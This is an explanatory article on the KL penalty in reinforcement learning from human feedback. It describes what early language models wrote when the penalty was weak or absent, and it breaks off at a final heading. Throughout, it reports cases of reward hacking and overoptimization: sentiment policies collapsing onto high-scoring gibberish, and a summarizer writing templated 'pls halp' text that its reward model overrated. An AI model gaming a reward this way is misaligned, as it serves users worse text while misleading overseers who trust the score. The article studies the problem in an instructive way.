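# What early language models wrote when the KL penalty was weak or absent

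## What is the KL penalty, and what was it meant to do?

The KL penalty is a term that researchers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces text, the text receives a score (the reward), and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring text more likely. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a frozen copy of its starting version. Its purpose is, roughly, to keep the output recognizable as human language while the score goes up.

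Between 2017 and 2022, several groups used reinforcement learning to make language models write cheerful prose, summarize posts and articles, hold conversations and negotiate. Most used a KL penalty or a substitute to keep the model close to its starting point. A few weakened or removed this constraint and published the results, which ranged from unreadable strings of words to clean sentences that had little to do with the prompt. Developers still use the penalty. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as the most popular safeguard of its kind as of 2026.

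### Training a model from human comparisons

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats. Pretraining sets the probabilities by having the model predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing. A pretrained model therefore gives ordinary English far more probability than incoherent strings of words, but pretraining is not designed to make the model's text especially cheerful, accurate or useful.

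To get those qualities, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained on human judgments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They began with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate texts and a paid labeler picked the best. They then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a text and outputs a single number. It started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer, and they trained it to give the labeler's choice the highest number of the four.

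In the last step, the reward model replaces the labeler. The model being trained, called the policy and written π, produces texts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then updates the policy, raising the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected and lowering the probability of those that led to worse ones. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in a single update, so that one odd batch of scores does not wreck the model.

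Ziegler and colleagues used about 5,000 human comparisons for their tasks on writing style and up to 60,000 for summarization, while the policy wrote two million texts in training. When two of the authors labeled the same examples, they picked the same text only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The reward model was therefore trained on a fairly small and unreliable set of comparisons, then used to score a very large number of texts from a policy that was changing in whatever direction raised the score.

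Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept this procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) but changed some parts. They first trained their models, which had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers compared two summaries at a time instead of four. The team collected the comparisons in large batches between training runs. Ziegler and colleagues had collected many of theirs while the policy was still training and found this hard to manage.

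### The penalized reward

Both teams trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text written in response, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. The policy currently gives the text probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it probability ρ(y|x). The reference model is a frozen copy of the model that training started from, which was the pretrained model in most of the 2019 experiments and the summary-imitating model in the 2020 ones. The KL coefficient β sets how much weight the comparison between π and ρ gets.

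If the policy and the reference model give a text the same probability, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. If the policy has become a hundred times more likely than the reference model to write a certain sentence, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the sentence loses 0.46 points of reward. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's own text, so a loss of 0.46 is noticeable but hardly prohibitive. The policy can still gain by writing a strange sentence if its score is high enough. Where the policy ends up therefore depends on both the penalty and the reward. In the ideal case, its probabilities are exactly the reference model's probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

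The average of log[π/ρ] over the texts that the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from which the penalty takes its name:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/ρ(y)]

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. To get a sense of the scale, suppose the reference model finishes "The film was…" with "fine" 90% of the time and "wonderful" 10% of the time, and training then changes those probabilities.

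| Policy after training | P("fine") | P("wonderful") | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Always "wonderful" | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Always "fine" | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |

The last two rows describe policies that each produce only a single word, yet one is about twenty times further from the reference model than the other. As Lambert explains, the measure becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. It increases much less when the policy merely stops producing some of what the reference model would have written. In practice nobody can sum over all possible texts, so programs sample texts from the policy and average the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models.

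The nats from each token add up over a text. In their main experiment on positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats over a continuation of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. A log ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times more likely than the reference model to write that continuation.

The total KL divergence is a safer figure to reason with than the KL per token. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the experimenters trained a model to play a teacher in a chat with a student, under total KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats, and the trained teacher began giving empty replies. They then lengthened the chat without raising the budget, which lowered the allowance per token. But empty replies stayed about as frequent under the smaller budget and became more frequent under the larger one. A policy can use its budget early to change its behavior, after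 which the reference model, given the conversation so far, is likely to continue that behavior.

### What the researchers wanted from it

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. One is that it works as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and a policy that always produces the same text has none. The connection shows when the penalty is written out in two parts:

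−β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] = −β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x)

The part with π, averaged over the policy's output, is β times the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. The part with ρ rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Stiennon and colleagues say the entropy part encourages the policy to explore and keeps it from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

Both teams also wanted to keep the policy producing text that the reward model could score reliably. A reward model learns from comparisons between texts, which at first come mostly from the starting model or from people. Its scores on very different text are extrapolations, and because training favors high scores, the policy will learn to produce text that the reward model overrates. Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current output, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summarization, but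 this is slower and more expensive than a penalty.

The remaining reason appears only in the 2019 paper and applies to its style tasks, where the penalty was part of the task definition. Labelers were instructed to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation, or the most vividly descriptive one. They were not asked to judge whether it made sense or stayed on the subject. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. This was reasonable while all the candidates came from a competent language model, because they would mostly be coherent anyway. But removing the penalty also removed much of the pressure on the model to write sensible English.

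For summarization, by contrast, the 2019 labeler instructions for Reddit posts already said that a good summary "makes sense on its own", and Stiennon and colleagues listed clarity among the things to judge. That is probably why the later paper names only the entropy bonus and the reward model's range as reasons for the penalty. It also gives some reason to expect that summaries would degrade differently from story continuations under a weak penalty, since a reward model for summaries has had at least some training in telling clear text from unclear text.

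### An idea from melodies and molecules

The KL penalty is older than training from human comparisons. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller pursues a goal while staying close to some prior behavior. They applied it to small recurrent networks that wrote melodies one note at a time, and later to networks that wrote molecules as strings of characters. Earlier projects had mostly used pretraining as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalized the network in training for diverging from it.

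They argued that hand-written rewards are incomplete. Their music reward consisted of textbook rules, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often, and nobody assumed that following these rules was enough to make a melody good. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying by c gives the expected reward minus c times the divergence, so c weights the KL penalty as β does in the later papers.

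For comparison, the experiment trained one network without the frozen copy. Like the others, it started from a network trained on 30,000 songs, but it then trained on the music rules alone. By the end, its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network. There were 38 possible notes and actions, so random notes would have had about the same average probability (1/38). The melodies still scored well on the rules, but they had lost their resemblance to the songs. The networks trained with the frozen copy kept more of that resemblance, and people in a listening study preferred their melodies to those of the original network.

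The molecule experiment gave an early sign that the KL penalty would not be enough by itself. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the network could exploit the reward by writing the one-letter molecule "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties for both to the reward.

### Choosing the strength

β affects how far the policy moves from its starting model, but does not fix the distance. Stiennon and colleagues list three runs with the same starting model and the same reward model. The policy ended 3.8 nats from its start with a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19 nats with 0.05, so halving β increased the distance fivefold. Their final models both used 0.05, but the smaller ended at 18 nats and the larger at 14. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs differing only in their random seed could finish at quite different distances, which made them hard to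 compare.

Their solution was to fix the distance and let β vary. At each step a controller measures the current KL divergence and computes its relative error against a target:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. At 15 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The corrections are deliberately small, and it takes about 35 of the largest increases in a row to double β. The controller kept the sentiment models near 10 nats and the descriptive ones near 6. For summarization the team went back to fixed coefficients, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

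### How an anchor can be weak

An anchor is anything that keeps a policy's language close to human text, and the KL penalty is the most common one. People use "weak anchor" loosely for experiments that had different problems, four of which are worth distinguishing.

The simplest case is a KL coefficient, β, of zero. The policy is then not penalized for diverging from the reference model, though it still diverges gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set β to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and saw the KL divergence rise steadily from zero, roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO's limit on each update slowed the rise, but it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so it doesn't cap the total divergence from the reference model.

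A coefficient above zero can also be too small, so that the reward for peculiar text exceeds the penalty. Researchers have deliberately set it this low. OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes lowering or raising the coefficient to get policies at different "optimization strengths" and asking labelers at what point the summaries got worse.

Overoptimization, which means training past the point where a higher score still indicates better text, depends on the reward model as well as on β. A policy can often move further from the original model without harm when the reward model was trained on more data. A penalty may only delay overoptimization. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, found that true quality depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. In their setup the penalty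 had much the same effect as stopping early, although they caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Finally, some projects never had a KL penalty but removed something else that kept the model close to human language. The negotiation experiments, for instance, interleaved reinforcement learning with supervised updates on human dialogue, so the informative comparison is between runs with and without those updates.

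Labels on published samples are also easy to misread, because "KL" can refer to the penalty's *coefficient* or to the *divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The number is generally the divergence reached, so a sample marked "KL = 0" comes from the untouched starting model and should be the most ordinary text on the list. A coefficient of 0 would instead mean that there was no penalty. The "KL 250" model of Stiennon and colleagues had drifted 250 nats under a very weak penalty. In the data released with OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), one summary comes from a policy named "sup4_ppo_rm3_kl10", presumably the run that ended at 9.4 nats with a coefficient of 0.07. Other labels give a *target* for the controller, and a higher target means a weaker penalty. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*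 (2022), the run without a penalty is marked "inf", for an infinite target, and the tightly held runs have targets of 0.02 and 0.05.

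## What did sentiment-trained models write without the penalty?

Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a language model trained for sentiment without the penalty wrote the same string of nonsense after every prompt and received an excellent score. This is the clearest published case, and it came from a task they had designed as a controlled test of their method. In 2022 two other groups trained models for sentiment with and without a penalty. Without it, one group's model collapsed in a similar way, while the other's wrote mostly readable film reviews that praised everything, so the lack of a penalty does not alone determine how bad the text becomes.

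### The mock sentiment task

When humans label the samples, nobody knows the exact reward function. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task where they knew it, so they replaced the labelers with a small network they had trained to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. They called this the mock sentiment task.

The policy was a version of GPT-2 with extra training on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens, about a sentence. The classifier then scored the excerpt and the continuation together. If it gave probability p to the text being positive, the reward was the log odds:

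r = log[p/(1 − p)]

The reward is 0 when p is 50%, 2.2 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 99%. The reward has no maximum, so the policy can always increase it a little by making the classifier more certain.

The team mainly wanted to know how many human judgments their method would need. They simulated a labeler who always chose the continuation with the highest classifier score, and trained a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as when it trained directly on the classifier's score. Those runs used a KL penalty with a target of 8 nats. The setup is also good for testing what happens without the penalty, because the classifier defines success on this task. Careless labelers or too few comparisons therefore can't explain a high score for bad text.

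### One string for every prompt

Ziegler and colleagues printed two continuations for each of three excerpts. In one excerpt a woman thinks about why she loves a man, in another a character called Palmer rolls her eyes at a visitor, and in the third someone wonders whether a man was really on an aircraft that exploded. GPT-2 without reinforcement learning continues all three in passable fiction. After training without a penalty, the policy gave the same continuation all six times:

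"! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

The policy's mean score was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. "Instantly" and "easily" are words a satisfied customer might use about a product, which is presumably why they scored well.

The repetition inside the string ("easily easily easily") is only weak evidence of damage, because models that have barely changed also get stuck in loops. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a policy only about 2 nats away from GPT-2. The short text repeats three times, in dull but grammatical sentences, that fashion is "no longer a matter of fashion".

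Repetition across prompts is much more informative. A policy that gives the same reply to a love story and a plane crash is no longer using the prompt. It must also have put nearly all its probability on one text, since six samples from a distribution with any real spread would not be identical. A string that never changes carries no information about the prompt, so it cannot be a private shorthand that the policy invented. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It studies new usage that looks strange to people but is internally coherent, and it excludes cases in which a sentiment reward led a model to repeat one token.

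An obvious remedy for a policy that always writes the same thing is to reward variety. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that targeted 30 nats. If that figure refers to the whole continuation, it is as much variety as an even choice among ten trillion texts. The policy did start to vary its output, but it varied it like this:

"initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly"

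The fragment "prisingly" is "surprisingly" without its first syllable. All six printed continuations contain "Love this ride instantly", and none is visibly connected to its excerpt. The mean score was again about +8.0, so the entropy bonus did not lower the reward. It also did not improve the English, because entropy is just as high for shuffled word fragments as for varied sentences.

### Reward against distance

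These policies had no limit on how far they could move from GPT-2. To see what happened at shorter distances, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model to different KL divergences and plotted reward against divergence. Reward rose as the divergence increased. According to the caption, the samples also became less natural, but the plot doesn't measure naturalness, so that claim is based on the team's reading of the samples.

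The team knew the reward function, so they could also estimate the best possible reward at each distance from the reference model. They sampled many continuations from that model and weighted each one by e^(r/β), the factor in the formula for the ideal policy. This works only at fairly short distances. At 20 nats, a typical text from the ideal policy is nearly half a billion times rarer in the reference model's output, so a sample of any practical size would contain almost no such texts. The trained policies kept earning more reward at distances where the team could no longer estimate the ideal.

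Where a trained policy could be compared with the ideal one, training on two million continuations produced clearly less reward than the ideal policy got at the same KL divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. A policy with this shortfall has changed in some ways that don't increase its reward. Some of the odd text at a given KL divergence may therefore come from incomplete training, and a better-trained policy might reach the same reward with more natural sentences.

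### With the penalty in place

When Ziegler and colleagues kept the penalty, a policy trained with the same classifier wrote readable English, but the style often didn't fit the text it was continuing. In one excerpt, a woman named Ailia gets to her feet "as calmly as possible" in front of a man called Gunnar. The policy continued: "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The continuation is fluent and clearly positive, but it reads more like a customer review than fiction.

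Training on human judgments worked better. With 5,000 comparisons and a KL target of 10 nats, the policy wrote continuations that fitted their scenes. Three labelers voted on each of 1,024 excerpts, and they preferred the policy's continuations to the original model's for 88% of the excerpts and to the classifier-trained model's for 77%. (The paper's introduction gives 86% for the first comparison, but the results table lists 86% as the figure for descriptive writing.) Using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

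The 88% measures only cheerfulness, and nobody asked the labelers to compare the gibberish with anything. The evidence for fluency is the printed samples. These are good English, but the policy had narrowed its range. Seven of the nine sentiment samples contain a smile, compared with none of the nine from the original model. These runs also gave a continuation a fixed reward of −1 if it had no period between its 16th and 24th tokens, which would have discouraged strings of loose words. Still, the penalty's pull toward GPT-2 seems to have been the main reason the text stayed fluent. In one accidental run, it kept the text fluent even after a bug had reversed the sign of the reward.

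### A yes-or-no reward

The log odds in the mock task have no upper limit, so the policy could always get a slightly higher reward. Korbak and colleagues got gibberish even with a capped reward. They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to write 40-token texts without a prompt. The reward was 1 if a classifier judged the text positive and 0 otherwise. One policy was trained on this reward alone with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes each text more likely in proportion to its reward. Another was trained with PPO and a KL penalty with a target of 6 nats. They repeated this with negative sentiment.

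They measured repetition in two ways. Distinct-1 is the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total, so it falls when a text repeats itself. Self-BLEU-5 measures how much different texts overlap in phrases of up to five words, so it rises when a policy keeps writing similar texts.

| Goal | Policy | Texts meeting the goal | KL divergence in nats | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
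| Positive | Original GPT-2 | 17% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Positive | No penalty | 100% | 80 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Positive | KL penalty | 98% | 6 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Negative | Original GPT-2 | 13% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Negative | No penalty | 100% | 70 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Negative | KL penalty | 95% | 6 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The penalty lowered the success rate very little here. The penalized policy met the positive sentiment goal 98% of the time while staying 6 nats from GPT-2. The unpenalized policy reached 100% but moved 80 nats away, and a typical text began "Beautis is stunningly, charm, charm, charm" and continued that way to the end. Such text received no more reward than a fluent compliment would have, and about one in six of GPT-2's original texts had already received the full reward. In a related task, a text received a reward of 1 if it contained the word "WikiLeaks". The unpenalized policy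 put the word in early and then filled the remaining space by repeating "committee chair", although the reward did not favor that phrase.

The counts of identical texts are more surprising. Among 10,000 texts from the unpenalized positive policy, one "charm" text appeared 87 times. Among 10,000 from the penalized policy, a newspaper's subscription notice thanking readers for "supporting the journalism that our community needs" appeared 992 times. The notice is probably common on the web, in which case GPT-2 already gave it a fairly high probability and the penalty for writing it was small. A KL penalty can therefore preserve the language and still let the policy repeat itself. The repetition in the 2019 samples was strong evidence of failure because the prompts were different each time.

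The unpenalized negative policy wrote lines such as "the evil poor evil annoying evil", but its Distinct-1 score was 0.83, almost the same as GPT-2's. That score seems inconsistent with the printed samples, one of which has only 11 different words out of 29. Even an accurate score would not detect text that is senseless but not repetitive. In the table, only the KL divergence of 70 nats clearly distinguishes this policy from the penalized one.

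The two policies also used different training algorithms, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues found the variation between random seeds negligible, so they did not report results across seeds.

### A milder failure on film reviews

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* comes closer to isolating the penalty's effect because it compares PPO runs that differ only in their KL target. GPT-2 was prompted with up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review and generated 48 more. A classifier trained on such reviews provided the reward. The results are averages over five random seeds.

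| KL target | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 34, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 34 options. The paper treats lower perplexity as a sign of more natural language. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. It is calculated over all the generated texts together, so it is not comparable with the Distinct-1 scores above.

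Removing the penalty greatly raised sentiment and made the text less natural and less varied. The number of word pairs that occurred exactly once was about 31% lower than in the run with a KL target of 0.1. That target is probably per token, which would allow about 5 nats over 48 tokens, similar to the allowance in Korbak and colleagues' penalized runs. There were no runs between this target and no penalty, so the table doesn't show whether the text got worse gradually or suddenly.

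The rise in perplexity is modest, and the samples are mostly English. The unpenalized policy continued a review of Ingmar Bergman's bleak war film *Shame* by writing "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" several times, with a different rating each time. It turned a plot summary about a missing wife into praise for "a wonderful family movie" called *A Very Merry Christmas*. According to the paper, the policy learned to produce positive phrases "regardless of the context". Even the penalized policy ended its continuation of the *Shame* review by urging people to buy the DVD.

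Human raters noticed a modest drop in coherence without the penalty. Three people rated each of 100 samples per model. Average coherence was 3.46 with the penalty and 3.16 without it, compared with 3.60 for the original GPT-2 and 4.13 for text by people. The average rating for positive sentiment rose from 3.58 to 4.36. The drop in coherence was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the raters agreed only weakly with one another, so its exact size is unreliable.

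High perplexity is not a reliable sign of a missing penalty either, because it reached 41.0 in runs that kept the penalty but changed the discount factor. The discount factor controls how much credit early tokens get for a reward at the end of the text. Sentiment in those runs was only 0.651, so the language became less natural without much gain in reward.

The experimenters also tried restricting the policy to tokens that were more likely under a recent copy of itself. Without a KL penalty, this did not help. Perplexity was 41.4 and sentiment was 0.858. Like the 2019 entropy bonus and PPO's own limit on updates, the restriction did not compare the policy with the original model.

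One likely reason these policies wrote clichés, when the earlier ones had written gibberish, is that they had much less training. They trained for 64,000 steps, whereas Ziegler and colleagues used two million continuations, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about fourteen times smaller. The prompts probably mattered too. Stock praise is a normal way to continue a film review, so a policy starting from GPT-2 could score highly while still writing ordinary English. In the 2019 mock task, the policy instead had to continue a novel with text that scored highly on a product-review classifier.

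## What did summaries look like when the reward model was pushed too far?

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty on a model that summarized Reddit posts and asked people to judge the results. One of the most heavily optimized policies wrote ungrammatical complaints that ended by begging for help, though each still related to the post. Unlike the 2019 sentiment task, this one used a reward model trained on human judgments of whether the text was clear and represented its source. Summaries had gone wrong in a different way in 2019, when the penalty was in place and the policy mostly copied sentences from the source text.

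### The rise and fall in quality

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different KL coefficients against rm3, an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts. The researchers measured quality by how often the labelers preferred the policy's version.

The team could set this against the reward model's own prediction. A reward model of this kind learns to give two summaries, A and B, scores such that

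P(labeler prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two summaries have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each will win half the time. If one leads by one point, the model predicts that it will win 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The team shifted the scores to make reference summaries average 0, so a policy's average score corresponds roughly to a predicted win rate against them.

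With a fairly strong penalty, the policies improved on the supervised model they started from. As the penalty got weaker, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual win rate fell behind, peaked and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences, so a higher score tended to mean a worse summary. According to OpenAI, the best summaries scored about as high as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. The reward model's training data included very little human writing that scored higher than this, so it is not surprising that its scores became unreliable there. Lambert says overoptimization is still common in reinforcement learning on language models.

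The training data for rm3 also shows how far it had to extrapolate. It learned from about 47,000 comparisons, and roughly four fifths of them involved only human-written summaries and ordinary output from supervised models. About 2,600 included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but that policy had moved only 1.8 nats from its starting point. Others included summaries chosen by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence produced by this selection is

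KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The largest N in rm3's training data was 63, which gives a KL divergence of 3.2 nats. One of the policies rm3 later scored was 250 nats from its starting point.

For the next reward model, the team collected about 12,000 comparisons that included summaries from policies trained against rm3, some of which were 19 nats from the supervised model. The final policies, trained against this reward model, ended at similar distances (14 and 18 nats) and wrote good summaries. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A distance of 18 nats was therefore not harmful in itself when the reward model was trained on summaries from policies that far from the supervised model.

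### Eight summaries from the "KL 250" model

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries by the policy that had moved 250 nats, and all of them follow roughly the same template. Someone stubbornly does something, or refuses to do it, despite a reasonable attempt at compromise. This harms two areas of life, and the writer wants it to change.

The summary of a post about gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a request to change "this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". All eight summaries contain the word "despite", three question marks in a row, "negatively effecting", some form of "thoght wise", "dumbass" and "pls". Six contain "stubbornly", four contain "postponees", and five end with "halp".

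Unlike the unpenalized sentiment policy, which gave the same string after every prompt, this policy repeated a template and filled its slots with material from the post, such as a landlord and a fridge in one summary and a roommate and the rent in another. The grammar is poor, but a reader can usually work out what a clause means.

Stiennon and colleagues say that the summaries, despite their low quality, "still reflect the rough gist of the post". The table compares the gymnastics summary with the full post, which OpenAI published. It compares the other three with reference summaries, so some details that look invented may come from the posts.

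| What the source says | What the policy kept | What it changed or added |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord has not repaired a fridge after a month and many discussions | The landlord, the fridge, the delay and the attempts to resolve it | A compromise offer and harm to the lease |
| An athletic man of 28 wants to take up gymnastics and asks if it is too late | His age, his sex and his interest in gymnastics | He is putting it off for "logistics reasons", which harms him "academically"; his question is missing |
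| A girlfriend is secretive on social networks in an otherwise open relationship | The girlfriend and the openness | She is "obsessively snooping" |
| Someone's replacement at work watches Netflix all day on a saved password | A workplace and the word "replacement" | An employee is delaying a replacement for "personal reasons"; Netflix and the password are missing |

The claim fits the fridge summary well, probably because that post really was a complaint about someone who kept putting something off. The gymnastics summary keeps the subject but turns an eager beginner into a man who refuses to begin. In the Netflix summary, even the subject is mostly gone. Another summary has the poster, who was tired of questions about old scars, asking to change "this dumbass shitty ass behavior of mine", so the poster takes the blame for what other people were doing. A more accurate claim is that the summaries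 usually kept the topic but often lost who did what and what the poster wanted to know.

### What the reward model could and could not detect

Some of these features match known strengths and weaknesses of the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be worse. The results below are for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same size as rm3 but apparently a later version, so they are only indirect evidence about rm3.

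The model scored a post's own title higher than the title of a random post 97% of the time. If rm3 was similarly good at this, a policy that ignored the post would have lost a lot of reward, which would explain why the summaries stayed on topic. The model was worse at judging sentence order, and scored a post's first three sentences higher in their original order than when shuffled only 68% of the time.

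The smaller reward model also favored summaries that asked for advice. One test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. When the experimenters added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries, the model preferred the altered version about 66% of the time. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

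This preference probably came from the data, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts concerned relationships, and a good summary of a request for advice often ends with the question. For three randomly chosen posts, the paper prints a summary from each of the two final policies, and all six end with a question, such as "What can I do to fix this?" The "pls halp" endings seem to exaggerate a habit that was appropriate in moderation.

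A bias toward length in the reward model may have encouraged padding like "both financially and relationally", which makes a summary longer and sounds informative. Labelers had edited some summaries to improve them, and the team checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. It did 87% of the time when the edit made the summary longer, but only 64% of the time when the edit made it shorter. Other people judging the same pairs preferred the edited version 89% and 76% of the time, respectively.

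None of the published tests explains the misspellings. The labelers' instructions said that a summary should match the style of the original post, but this came last on a list that gave more weight to earlier items. Reddit users write "pls" and "halp", so a reward model could have learned to tolerate or even favor such spellings, but this is speculation.

The distance from the reference model doesn't explain what kind of text each policy wrote either. Summaries could have up to 48 tokens, so 250 nats is about 5 nats per token. Korbak and colleagues' policy that repeated "charm" had moved 80 nats over 40 tokens, or 2 nats per token. The comparison is rough because the two policies started from different models, but the summarizer had apparently moved further, and its text was still much more closely related to its prompt. What the reward could detect seems to have mattered at least as much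 as the distance.

### Optimizing word overlap

Like a learned reward model, ROUGE fails when a model is optimized against it too strongly. ROUGE is an older, automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with three of their reward models, using each to pick the best of N summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, for N up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower.

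The reference summary gets a perfect ROUGE score, so a model can't score higher by writing a better one. ROUGE is also largely insensitive to the order of sentences. When labelers compared pairs of summaries from the supervised models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from the policy trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

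Best-of-N sampling keeps summaries close to the reference model's language, because it selects only from summaries that model wrote. Even with 2,048 candidates, the KL divergence is only 6.6 nats, and reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 candidates. The selected summaries therefore could not have developed a dialect like the KL 250 model's. Their quality still declined after the peak, because keeping a model close to ordinary language does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

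Closeness to the reference model is not a good measure of quality either. Labelers preferred the summary that the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model gave a higher probability 59% of the time when that model had written the summaries, but only 48% of the time when the larger policy trained on human feedback had written them. Part of the reason may be that shorter texts usually have higher probabilities, while labelers tended to like longer summaries. The KL penalty uses this kind of probability to keep the policy close to the reference model, but once summaries are fairly good, the probability doesn't help much in telling which is better.

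### Copying with the penalty in place

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers in 2019 with a KL penalty throughout, and the models' language did not break down. But after training on 60,000 human comparisons, the models became what the team called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

One post was a fan's long tribute to the musician Emma Blackery. The policy skipped an opening remark about YouTube and copied the next four sentences almost word for word, beginning with "I am a musician myself". Skipping introductions was typical. The Reddit policy began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also avoided copying such openings, so this is not evidence that the reward model had learned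 to discourage copying them.

Copying had a real advantage, which was accuracy. The team checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for statements that the source didn't support:

| Model | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised training only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
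| Reinforcement learning only (the copiers) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

(The paper's text gives the copiers' accuracy as 90% and 95%, which doesn't quite match these counts.) The models that paraphrased often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false.

Labelers preferred the copies to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they slightly preferred the output of a program that simply copied the first three sentences, and the trained policies beat that program only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news. Some of the references were weak. For example, the user's own summary of the Emma Blackery post was "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

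### Why the labels were at fault

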